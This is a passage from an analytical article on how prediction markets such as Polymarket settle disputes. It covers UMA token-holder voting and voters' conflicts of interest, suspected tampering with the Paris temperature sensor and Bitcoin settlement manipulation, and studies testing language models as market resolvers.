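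Wood and Bush filed their complaint in a New York state court on 3 July, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices. They want the dollar per share that "Yes" would have paid, triple damages and an injunction, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). The defendants include Polymarket's companies and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, but not the UMA holders who cast the votes. Mint's *The Mysterious Crypto Judges Who Settle Polymarket Disputes* notes that Polymarket's terms of use say the company is not responsible for disputes over how contracts resolve. That position is harder to defend if the company's clarification determined the result.

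It appears to have done so in at least one other case. In March 2026, about $12 million depended on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor writes that the price of "Yes" climbed to 96.5 cents on 29 March with no fresh news, apparently because someone with roughly 10% of the vote announced on Discord that they were voting "Yes". Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to "No".

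Whoever bought at 96 cents lost nearly everything. Trading stays open during a dispute, so a large voter could buy shares, announce a vote, and sell at the higher price, profiting even if the vote later goes the other way. There is no sign that this voter did so, but the possibility means that counting changed outcomes will miss some of the profit available to judges.

Polymarket also once refunded traders after a vote, announcing that UMA had got the answer wrong. This is a kind of appeal, but only the company can grant it, and it has to be willing to pay.

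### Judges with bets of their own

Nothing prevents UMA holders from voting on disputes over their own bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. It also found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five (summarised in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). Gensyn puts the number of such disputes at more than 300 in a year.

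A few wallets hold most of the voting power. Nine accounted for roughly half of the tokens voted in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money. Gensyn credits this figure to the Journal, but Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) makes clear that it comes from a separate Bloomberg analysis. The Journal similarly found that the ten largest wallets had more than half of the votes in most disputes. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people could be in control. Gensyn adds that the nine wallets were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted in, which could be because their owners are excellent judges or because their votes decided the result.

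Devor's analysis for Barron's took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA holders had decided and found that 36 of them (72%) included voters with active bets. The Journal's figure for such conflicts of interest was 20%. The two newspapers may have sampled different disputes or matched wallets differently. Both probably missed people who bet from wallets that nobody could connect to them.

All the conflicted voters in the Barron's sample voted for the side they had bet on. This doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is "Yes" will naturally buy "Yes" and vote for it. A fairer test would compare them with equally well-informed voters who had no bet. A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, told the Journal that the only alternative to traders with conflicts was "morons" without them. Scout has a point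 about knowledge, since traders have usually read the rules and followed the news, but this is a poor argument for letting them vote without disclosing their bets.

Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes "were meaningless to the final resolution". If he is right, each result would have been the same without them. His claim doesn't account for voters who follow a large holder to avoid a penalty, and it can only cover bets that somebody has traced.

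Polymarket replied that voters who get the answer wrong lose tokens, which deters them "regardless of any external position". But a large enough position can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a voter has committed 10,000 dollars' worth of UMA and would gain 50,000 dollars from a false "Yes". If their vote has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, cheating gains them 500 dollars on average, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter them. If the chance is 40%, cheating gains them 20,000 dollars on average, which is more than they would lose even if the penalty took every token. The penalty therefore works best on small voters, who can do the least harm. If the false answer wins, honest voters lose tokens instead.

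Polymarket also told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the past 12 months. The figure is plausible, because in the data behind *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration*, users had disputed 0.4% of events (558 of about 140,600) by October 2025, and not every dispute reaches a vote. For most bets, such as who won a football match, the two-hour window seems to work well.

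The share is much larger when measured in money. In April 2026 UMA holders decided 230 contracts with more than 1 billion dollars in total trading volume, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. Polymarket's main platform handled 10.7 billion dollars in June, its busiest month up to then. The comparison is rough, since a contract's volume can build up over several months, but it suggests that the voters decide closer to a tenth of the trading than to a fifth of a percent. This would make sense if people mostly dispute big markets. Disputes are also increasing, with more by mid-May 2026 than in all of 2025.

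Polymarket could decide disputes itself, as its rival Kalshi does, and Nic Carter, a venture capitalist, told the Journal that it should. Chepkova explains that outsourcing the decisions had helped Polymarket argue that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the jurisdiction of the American derivatives regulator. Its newer American platform doesn't use UMA, but most of its trading takes place on the international one, which does. A company that rules on its own markets has the same problem as eBay, but traders at least know who is responsible for the decision.

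### Approved proposers and new contracts

Polymarket and UMA have so far changed the steps around the vote more than the vote itself. In August 2025 UMA approved a new version of its oracle that accepts proposals only from approved addresses, though anyone can still challenge a proposal. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses, belonging to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy.

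The change addressed a common problem in which inexperienced users proposed outcomes too early, lost their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days. It also makes it harder to get a false answer past the two-hour window, because proposing is no longer open to everyone. It would have done little about the minerals dispute, since large token holders kept all their votes. Critics saw it as a step towards centralisation and thought clearer rules would do more good.

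According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can make a proposal, but this is probably out of date. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026), which in July audited UMA's connection to Polymarket's new contracts, lists approved proposers among the current oracle's controls.

According to Polymarket's documentation, the new contracts, called Protocol V2, now run on the Polygon blockchain beside the old ones. One of the new contracts collects results from several "reporter" programs and passes the final answer to the market. UMA owns the reporter that OpenZeppelin examined. UMA's staff open each question and set its bond and challenge window, which other administrators can change for individual markets. Only an approved account can make a result final. The system also keeps a permanent record of every clarification, which should make it easier to establish what the rules were on a given day,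 but it doesn't stop Polymarket from issuing clarifications after the deadline.

The first challenge still opens a new round. UMA's voters decide on the original proposal, but their decision settles only the abandoned round, and the market resolves according to the new one. A trader whose side wins the first vote could therefore still lose the bet.

OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity flaws. One of the medium-severity flaws, which UMA has since fixed, could have left markets stuck after a change to the minimum challenge window, and only an administrator or arbitrator on Polymarket's side could then have resolved them. OpenZeppelin assumed that everyone with special permissions is honest, and these people now control more of the process than one would expect from an open vote among token holders. They can rescue a market from a technical fault, but the code sets no deadline for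 doing so. If the approved account never finalises a result, the traders' money can stay locked indefinitely.

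## A Paris thermometer and five-minute Bitcoin bets: tampering with the evidence

A judge with no stake in the outcome will still pay the wrong person if somebody has altered the facts of the case. This seems to have happened on Polymarket in April 2026, in bets on the temperature in Paris. Two months later, a study found signs that traders had repeatedly moved the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds to win bets on it, again without needing to influence a judge.

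### A sudden warm spell at the airport

Polymarket reportedly settled its Paris temperature bets on a single sensor, which the national weather service, Météo-France, runs near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Euronews (2026), the reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures and the consensus had been 18°C. One user who had bet heavily on more than 21°C made almost €30,000. Gensyn reports that one trader won over $21,000, though the two figures may refer to different bets.

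*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim) reports that Polymarket users won bets on unexpected temperature spikes twice in April. Each time, the total bet was more than double the typical amount for a Paris temperature contract that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

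After examining the data and inspecting the station, Météo-France complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data system. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People online speculated that someone had used a portable heat source, and the authorities were still investigating in late April.

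This is strong evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor, but weaker evidence about who did it. Someone watching the live readings could have bought shares just after the jump without having caused it. The blockchain records the time of each trade, which should help investigators, because a large bet at long odds placed before the reading moved would be much harder to explain.

In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). The order doesn't establish what happened at the airport. Polymarket has challenged it (Dawson, 2026, *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator’s blocking action*).

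If the rules of a bet name one sensor, that sensor's reading is the right answer under the rules, even when it is wrong about the temperature in Paris. A careful UMA voter would therefore rule for the cheat, and so would an AI judge that follows the rules. Bonds don't help either, since whoever proposes the false temperature is correct under the rules and gets the bond back. Tampering with a thermometer is also far cheaper than buying enough UMA tokens to swing a vote, which would cost millions of dollars. It takes little more than a trip to the airport, though the attacker risks arrest.

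### An edited map and a late website

The political economist Andrew Hall describes a similar problem in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z crypto. The rules of a contract on who controlled territory in Ukraine named a particular online map, and someone allegedly edited the map to change the result. The allegation is less well documented than the Paris spikes. If it is true, whoever edited the map effectively decided the bet without posting a bond or facing a vote.

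A single source can also produce a bad result when nobody cheats. Another contract let traders bet on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end, and its rules relied on the website of the federal Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its website until the next day. Traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their money.

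Official sources can have an interest in the answer, too. More than $6 million depended on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A rule that relied on official information would have paid a different side than one that relied on credible reporting. An AI judge can read both accounts, but its decision depends mostly on which one it is instructed to trust.

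### Ten seconds before the close

Tampering can also mean briefly changing the real world instead of faking a report about it. In 2022, as Gensyn recounts, someone drove up the price of a thinly traded cryptocurrency called MANGO, borrowed against the inflated tokens and left with roughly $114 million. People had actually paid that price, but it was a poor measure of what the tokens were worth.

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts created a similar opportunity on a much smaller scale. A new contract opened every five minutes and paid one dollar per "Up" share if Bitcoin ended the period at or above its starting price. An oracle called Chainlink supplied the starting and ending prices. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied 16,073 of these contracts, from their launch on 12 February to 8 April 2026.

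Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and an "Up" share costs 5 cents. A trader spends 500 dollars on 10,000 shares and then buys enough Bitcoin to lift the price. If this works one time in three, the shares are worth about 3,300 dollars on average. Buying a million dollars' worth of Bitcoin and reselling it at a 0.05% loss costs another 500 dollars. The trader only needs to keep the price up until the close, because later prices don't affect the contract.

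Dai and colleagues could not observe traders' intentions, so they looked for traces that such trades would leave on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Before the contracts existed, the last ten seconds of a five-minute period looked like most other ten-second stretches. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in those seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. In contracts still close to even odds, where a small price move could change the winner, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others.

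The price also tended to move back. In the close contracts, about a quarter of the final move disappeared within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. If traders had been reacting to news, the price should mostly have stayed at its new level.

The researchers then flagged the 10% of contracts with the most lopsided final trading, relative to the usual level in the same contract. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in ordinary contracts. This alone doesn't prove manipulation, since any large purchase in the last few seconds makes "Up" more likely, whatever the buyer's reason.

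Hedging is an innocent motive that could explain some of the late trading in close contracts, but it fits poorly with the reversals of near-certain results. A firm that has sold many "Up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, so it might buy Bitcoin to protect itself. But it would normally buy gradually, as it sold the shares, and it has little risk left to hedge once the contract is almost decided.

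### Who lost, and how much

Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. They roughly broke even in the other contracts but made $8.2 million in the flagged ones, where ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

These totals may well be too high, because a rule that selects winners also selects lucky people. Lucky winners would be expected to break even in other contracts too, so breaking even there doesn't distinguish luck from manipulation. In July, Heid (2026) reported a much lower figure in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, with about $1.28 million moving from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. The $7.6 million comes from the paper's November revision and covers only the flagged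 contracts.

The paper's theoretical model suggests that manipulation also hurts people who never trade with a manipulator. Once Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to push up the price, they raise their prices less in response to any late purchase. The closing price then tends to be slightly too low for people holding "Up". In one numerical example, an "Up" share that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time. Unlike the manipulator, an ordinary buyer can't make up for this by pushing the price.

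In this model, Bitcoin's closing price also becomes a worse guide to its value, much as Frankel and Kartik's theory would predict.

### Longer bets and averaged prices

The researchers proposed longer contracts or settling on an average price at the close. Bitcoin usually moves further in fifteen minutes than in five, so fewer contracts end with the price close enough to the threshold for a small push to change the outcome. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts used the same oracle and were already popular, but late trading around them rose only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards.

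Averaging makes a short push less effective. If the result depends on the average price over the last 60 seconds, a ten-second push counts for only a sixth as much, so moving the average by 0.03% would require moving the price by 0.18%. Someone could push for the whole minute instead, but that should cost more and give other traders time to respond.

Polymarket announced a change of this kind on 30 July, a month after the first version of the paper appeared. It began averaging on 7 August and moved the five-minute contracts to a 60-second average a week later. In the 79 days before the change, late trading against a favourite with at least a 90% chance coincided with an upset 27% of the time. In the 79 days from 14 August, the rate fell to 2.5%, close to the 2% in ordinary contracts. The researchers also found no sign that manipulators had switched to pushing the price throughout the minute.

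The 921 wallets that met the paper's definition of a manipulator before the change made $7.4 million in flagged contracts before it and about $8,000 afterwards. The drop in upsets is better evidence than the drop in profits, because a group chosen for its past winnings would probably have done worse anyway. The drop in upsets and the weaker pattern in the fifteen-minute contracts are together strong evidence that many of the earlier trades were meant to change the result.

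Averaging would also have helped in Paris. A reading that is 4°C too high for twelve minutes raises the hour's average by only 0.8°C. But people who bet on the day's highest temperature may not want to bet on the highest hourly average instead, and a cheat could heat a sensor for longer.

### When more sources help

If three weather stations report 18°C, 18°C and a false 30°C, their average is 22°C, so one bad sensor can still decide the bet. The middle value is 18°C, and changing it much would require tampering with a second station. If each attempt carries a 20% risk of getting caught, two attempts carry a 36% risk.

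This works only if the sources are independent. Ten weather websites that copy their figures from the airport sensor amount to one source. The Bitcoin contracts were supposed to have this protection, because Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges and repeatedly takes the median. But traders quickly buy Bitcoin where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which keeps the exchanges' prices close together. A large purchase on Binance could therefore move the combined price too. In about 15% of contracts, the Binance price and Chainlink's combined price ended on different sides of the starting price, so moving the Binance price didn't guarantee a win.

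News reports raise the same difficulty. Hall thinks planting a false story in a major outlet would be expensive but that smaller outlets might be vulnerable. An AI judge that finds the same claim on five websites would need to determine whether each site had checked it independently or four had copied it from the fifth.

Using more sources also means more disagreement between them even when nobody has tampered with the data. Two stations in different parts of Paris can differ by a degree, which matters if the bet has a 22°C threshold. Gensyn acknowledges that a single source may be more accurate when nobody is cheating and that consulting several costs more. The rules must also specify how to combine the readings, or the parties will argue about averages and medians, as they could have done under the draft *RFC*.

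A cheaper approach is to rely on one good sensor and turn to the others only if its reading differs from theirs by more than, say, 2°C. This would probably have caught the Paris spike. But the losing side could then cast doubt on a true reading by tampering with the other stations, so the rules should require several of them to disagree with the main sensor before its reading is questioned.

### Photographs that only one side can take

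Many small claims have no second source of evidence. If a buyer says that a 100-dollar jacket arrived torn, the only evidence may be the buyer's photograph, and image generators can now produce a convincing tear in seconds. The same goes for a landlord's picture of a cracked table or a repair bill that a driver sends to an insurer. A company might send an inspector for a 20,000-dollar loss but can't afford to send one for a jacket.

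An AI judge could look for signs of editing, but even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest people. Suppose 2% of claims rely on a fake photograph, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine photographs. Among 1,000 claims, it would flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine photographs, so nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask for more evidence, but not to reject the claim. A cheat with access to the detector could also keep producing images until one passed.

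Asking for something that is harder to fake often works better. The buyer can be asked to return the jacket, for example, which costs an honest person some postage and takes away most of the profit from lying. A landlord can be required to have the tenant approve photographs of the flat on the first day, before either side knows whether there will be a dispute. The photographs will show whether the table was already cracked, though not who cracked it.

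### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that lets anyone check who issued a record and whether it has changed since. It would stop a seller from altering a courier's delivery record or adding a zero to a bank statement. Forging a signed record requires stealing the issuer's signing key or getting the issuer to sign something false, and both are usually harder than editing a document.

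But a signed record can still be false. The airport sensor could have signed every reading and still reported the wrong temperature, and an employee with permission to edit a map could publish a properly signed false version. A camera's signature can show which camera took a photograph, but the photograph might be of someone else's broken table or a fake image on a screen. Gensyn reports that in 2019 an operator in Chainlink's network passed on a wrong exchange rate for the Korean won because the data it received contained an error. Traders profited from the mistake, and the only remedy was to reverse their trades, which a smart contract with irreversible payments would not allow.

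## Language models as resolvers of prediction markets

Even when the evidence is sound, someone has to decide how it settles a bet. In January 2026, Andrew Hall, writing for a16z crypto, proposed leaving that decision to a language model that traders can inspect before betting.

### A judge named in advance

Hall's procedure has four steps:

1. When a market opens, its creator writes the rules in ordinary language and names the exact version of the model, the prompt, and the sources that the model may consult.
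2. The creator commits all of this to the blockchain, so nobody can change it later.
3. Traders read it, and those who dislike the setup don't trade.
4. Once the event is over, the named model runs with the recorded prompt, and the contract pays according to the output.

Hall sets four criteria for any way of settling bets. It should resist manipulation, get most answers right, let traders know beforehand exactly how it will work, and convince them that it favours nobody. UMA's token vote has trouble meeting the last criterion because voters can bet on the disputes they decide. Hall sees the same weakness in credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has happened, and critics complain about secrecy and conflicts of interest.

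A model owns no tokens and can't take a bribe, though its operator can. Naming the model version in advance also makes it harder to bias the model by planting text in its training data, because training ended before the market opened and an attacker would have had to guess the question.

Under Hall's proposal, people would still choose which models to trust and decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. That seems sensible, but losing traders will then claim that the answer was obviously wrong, and whoever rules on their complaints will have the discretion that the design was supposed to remove.

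### Predictable, not perfect

Models make mistakes, but Hall argues that a judge "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". If traders know that a model reads the word "suit" strictly, they will pay less for "Yes" shares.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the model answers "Yes" 95% of the time if it happens and 15% of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of a "Yes" is then 55%, so a fair price for a "Yes" share is 55 cents. Traders who know these error rates lose nothing on average from the model's mistakes.

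However, the price no longer shows how likely the event is. Hall criticises existing markets for this, because their prices mix the chance of the event with guesses about how a flawed system will rule. A known bias still distorts the price, though it is better than an unknown one. It also hurts people who use a bet as insurance. A farmer who bets on a drought needs the money when the drought comes, and having paid a fair price does little to help if the model wrongly rules that there was no drought.

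Some traders won't know the model's error rates. A professional can run the model on hundreds of old questions before betting, but somebody with 50 dollars at stake probably won't.

### The same prompt, a different winner

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The chips that run the model do thousands of calculations at once, and slight variations in the order in which these finish can add up to a different output. A trader who lost could run the same model again and get the opposite ruling.

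Some models change their rulings between runs much more often than others. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* tested five models, running each three times on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in only 64% of them. The full breakdown implies a roughly 24% chance that two of its runs disagree about a given market, compared with about 3% for Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the variation may come from web searches that returned different pages.

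Unstable answers are most dangerous when one person controls the runs. If a model answers "No" 70% of the time on a borderline question, someone who wants a "Yes" and can quietly run it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one. The rules should therefore specify who runs the model and which run counts. They could also make the result more predictable, though not more correct, by requiring a majority vote over 15 runs, which would give "No" about 95% of the time.

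A company called EigenAI says it can remove the randomness. Bankless reports that EigenAI's system produced identical outputs in all of 10,000 test runs, using one type of chip and custom software that does the calculations in a fixed order. Anyone can challenge a result, and independent verifiers then repeat the calculation on secure hardware. If their output differs, the original operator loses money. This would catch an operator who falsified the model's output, but it wouldn't help a trader who disputes the model's interpretation of the rules.

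Repeating a ruling also requires the same model and the same evidence. Hall writes that the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once the creator commits to it. That is true of a model whose weights anyone can download, because the blockchain can store a fingerprint of the file. For a model hosted on a company's servers, the blockchain stores only the model's name. The company may retire the model before a long-running market closes, as the commenter on the *RFC* warned, so the contract needs to specify a successor or who gets the money back. Web pages also change, so the rules would need to require saved copies of whatever the model read.

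Even a perfectly repeatable model may not be predictable in Hall's sense. Traders can check the ruling afterwards, but when they place their bets they can't run the model on evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### Easy football scores and hard politics

In early 2025, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes for the oracle company Chainlink (*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*). Their system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected full web pages, and then reasoned its way to an answer. In 89.3% of cases, that answer matched the outcome on which Polymarket had paid.

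The system had trouble with questions about time, such as how often Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin in March or whether one announcement came before another. News articles rarely state these facts directly, and search results mix reports from before and after an event.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. For each question, the models received the same web sources, up to ten, and each answered yes or no. Kota's best method weighted the three answers by the models' confidence and was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "No".

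Both tests found much better results on sports than on politics or cryptocurrency:

| Type of question | Vass and colleagues | Kota |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |

Sports questions are easier to resolve than political ones. A football match ends at a definite time and dozens of reliable sites publish the score, while a political question may depend on whether an announcement counts as a deal. Overall accuracy therefore depends a lot on the mix of questions. At the rates Vass and colleagues found, a site with 80% sports questions and 20% politics would get about 97% right, and one with the opposite mix about 87%.

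Scores on cryptocurrency questions are easier to improve. Many of these questions are about the price at a particular moment, which is hard to find with a search engine but easy to get from a price feed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a bot built by UMA was right 99.3% of the time on sports and asset prices, partly because it looked prices up directly. The bot's overall accuracy was only 75%, but many of its errors came from answering before the deadline.

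According to the survey, 98.2% of the answers that people submit to UMA's oracle are correct. Replacing those people with the system that Vass and colleagues tested would produce about six times as many wrong first answers. The real gap could be larger, because Vass and colleagues chose markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which journalists tend to cover well, and, as Kota points out, didn't exclude events that GPT-4o might have learned about in training.

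However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. They should be better at reasoning about dates, but better reasoning cannot supply a fact that is missing from the sources.

### Three models that make the same mistakes

Kota mainly wanted to know whether a panel of models does better than a single one. The panel consisted of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. Alone, the models were right between 81.2% and 82.4% of the time. A simple majority vote reached 82.9%. A weighted vote did better, but it beat the best single model by only 12 questions out of 1,189, which could easily be luck.

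When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. If the three models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all three models answered "No" because none of their ten sources, all old forecasts, reported it.

Kota required a yes or no every time and suggests also allowing an answer of "insufficient evidence". UMA's bot already has a similar option, "Too Early". Such an option would probably have prevented the S&P mistake, since the models had identified their sources as forecasts. But a dishonest trader who expects to lose might try to make the evidence unclear so that the model gives no answer, especially if the rules refund everyone in that case.

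In a second design, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers. This version was right only 76.1% of the time, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. The detailed figures offer little support for that explanation, because the discussion changed only 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't account for a gap of about 80 questions.

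Most of the accuracy gap between the two versions existed before the models discussed anything. When all three models agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time in this version and 88% in the other. Something other than the discussion must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompts. The experiment is decent evidence that discussion didn't help much, but weak evidence that it did harm.

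Disagreement between the models was more useful as a warning. When all three independently gave the same answer, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% when they split two to one. When they agreed and were also highly confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 98% of the time. A market could pay out automatically on these questions and send the rest to people. Kota chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions, so the 98% may be slightly too high.

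Agreement among the models can't reveal a mistake they all share, and 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors were unanimous. Agreement also offers little protection against planted evidence, because a convincing false article among the shared sources would reach every model and could lead them all to agree confidently on the wrong answer.

Kota describes a different check in UMA's bot, which compares its answer with the current Polymarket price. This will catch some silly mistakes, because traders usually know what happened. But prices can mislead, as they did in the market on Trump's talk with Xi Jinping, and a judge that relies on the price gives traders another reason to try to move it.

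### Agreeing with UMA

Most markets are easy, so a judge's performance on disputed ones matters more. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (April 2026) tested five models only on disputed markets that had reached a final result. The models could search the web and received Polymarket's rules. Each model's verdict was the majority of its three answers. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 89.58% of the markets, with Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 close behind. GPT-4o matched it in 78.38%, and a version of GPT-4o built for search in 71.43%. The best model matched the final result in 47 more markets than the worst, so the contract's choice of model would have mattered a lot to traders with money in these disputes.

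These percentages measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. A model that said there was no Ukrainian minerals deal would lose a point for disagreeing with UMA's "Yes". Suppose 10% of the final results were wrong. DeepSeek's true accuracy would be nearly 100% if it disagreed with all of those results, and about 80% if it agreed with all of them. To find out which is closer, someone independent would have to judge the disputed markets without knowing how UMA or the models had ruled.

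The models may also have seen UMA's decisions. The researchers instructed them in the prompt to use only information from before each decision, and the study describes no other safeguard. A live search about Zelensky's suit can easily bring up an article on how the market ended, which may influence a model's ruling despite the instruction. Leaks can't have decided every case, because the best model still disagreed with UMA about one time in ten, but they could have raised the scores by an unknown amount. A better test would have the models rule on new disputes before the vote, or search only a copy of the web saved beforehand.

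Some of the cases may not have gone to a vote. The study's example of a typical history is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a final result. Under Polymarket's procedure, such a market pays out on the second proposal without a vote because nobody challenged it. Many of these disputes may have arisen only because somebody proposed an answer too early, and those questions are easy for a model to answer later.

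Finally, the study gives every market the same weight, so the suit dispute counts as much as a tiny market. The results are reasonable evidence that a good model usually reaches the same answer as the existing system, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle the few contentious cases, which are the main reason to want a different judge.

### Can a model spot a bad contract?

Fixing unclear rules before anyone bets would take less effort than settling disputes afterward. Two groups tested whether AI can predict from a contract's text whether people will dispute it, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

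*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* tested whether four models could tell 549 disputed markets from 549 undisputed ones. The models were given the markets' rules and dates, along with 12 worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, classifying 57% of the markets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper concludes that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules doesn't seem to be decisive.

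*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, from Hall's research group, is more optimistic. The group collected 10,000 sets of rules from Kalshi and Polymarket, although the main results concern Polymarket. GPT-4.1 scored each set from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, such as failing to name a source. The researchers then trained a separate statistical model to predict disputes from these scores and tested it on contracts left out of the training data. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model ranked the disputed one as riskier about three times in four.

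The difference between 57% and 75% is smaller than it looks, because 57% is the share of contracts sorted correctly into risky and safe, while 75% is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Sorting requires a cutoff between risky and safe, which ranking does not. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, ranking 75% of pairs correctly corresponds to sorting about 68% of contracts correctly.

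Training probably explains much of the remaining difference. Hall's group used thousands of past cases to learn which flaws go with disputes, while the other models had only 12 examples and their own judgment. GPT-4o did worse than chance, classifying only 40% of the contracts correctly. It flagged 46% of the undisputed contracts but 26% of the disputed ones. Reversing all its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models achieved, so the text did contain useful information that GPT-4o misinterpreted.

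The groups also defined disputes differently. The first counted every challenge by a user. Hall's group excluded challenges that UMA dismissed because the answer had been proposed too early, and it separately tracked markets with a second challenge. Clearer wording can do little to stop someone from proposing an answer a day early, so including such cases makes the market's text look less informative.

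Hall's result still needs a test on markets that are open now. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have memorized famous disputes, which could have affected its scores. They also note that vague rules may not be the cause, because events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for.

A contract's text will probably never be enough to predict disputes very precisely, because most loopholes never matter. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a contract on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. The contract counted being "prevented from fulfilling his duties" as out of power, and the column discusses whether half an hour stuck in an elevator would qualify. A careful reader can find that loophole, but it causes a dispute only if such an event happens.

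Disputes are also rare. In the sample from Hall's group, contracts with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best. But if about 0.4% of all markets lead to disputes, a group with three times that risk would have disputes in only about 1.2% of its markets. A bad grade therefore justifies spending ten minutes rewriting the rules, but is a poor reason to reject a market.

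Kalshi uses an internal AI agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude, to test the wording of its contracts, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. Kalshi's founders had earlier recruited debate graduates from Yale to look for weaknesses in the contracts.

### Markets that pay on a model's answer

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known prediction markets, don't let a language model make the final decision. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, Kalshi's markets team decides when a contract has met its criteria and treats a trader's request to settle as only a suggestion. Polymarket still sends its disputes to UMA. A faster judge would have many cases to handle, since more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had already gone to arbitration in 2026 when Chepkova wrote in June.

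Chainlink's price feeds for Polymarket's Bitcoin bets don't need a language model. For questions such as whether a geopolitical event has happened, Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* says the company is building a system that combines AI models with several data providers and trading data.

Delphi, which Gensyn launched in April 2026, is the clearest example of a market that pays on a model's ruling. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* states that an AI model settles every market on the site. *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, by the cryptocurrency broker FalconX, says that few if any other platforms work this way. AskMagnus, a smaller site, also has an AI agent determine the outcome, but traders then have 24 hours to dispute it, according to the site's *How Are Prediction Markets Resolved*.

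Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, told The Block in *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* that Delphi is aimed at niche subjects that Polymarket and Kalshi would never cover. a16z crypto, which published Hall's essay, has invested in Gensyn.

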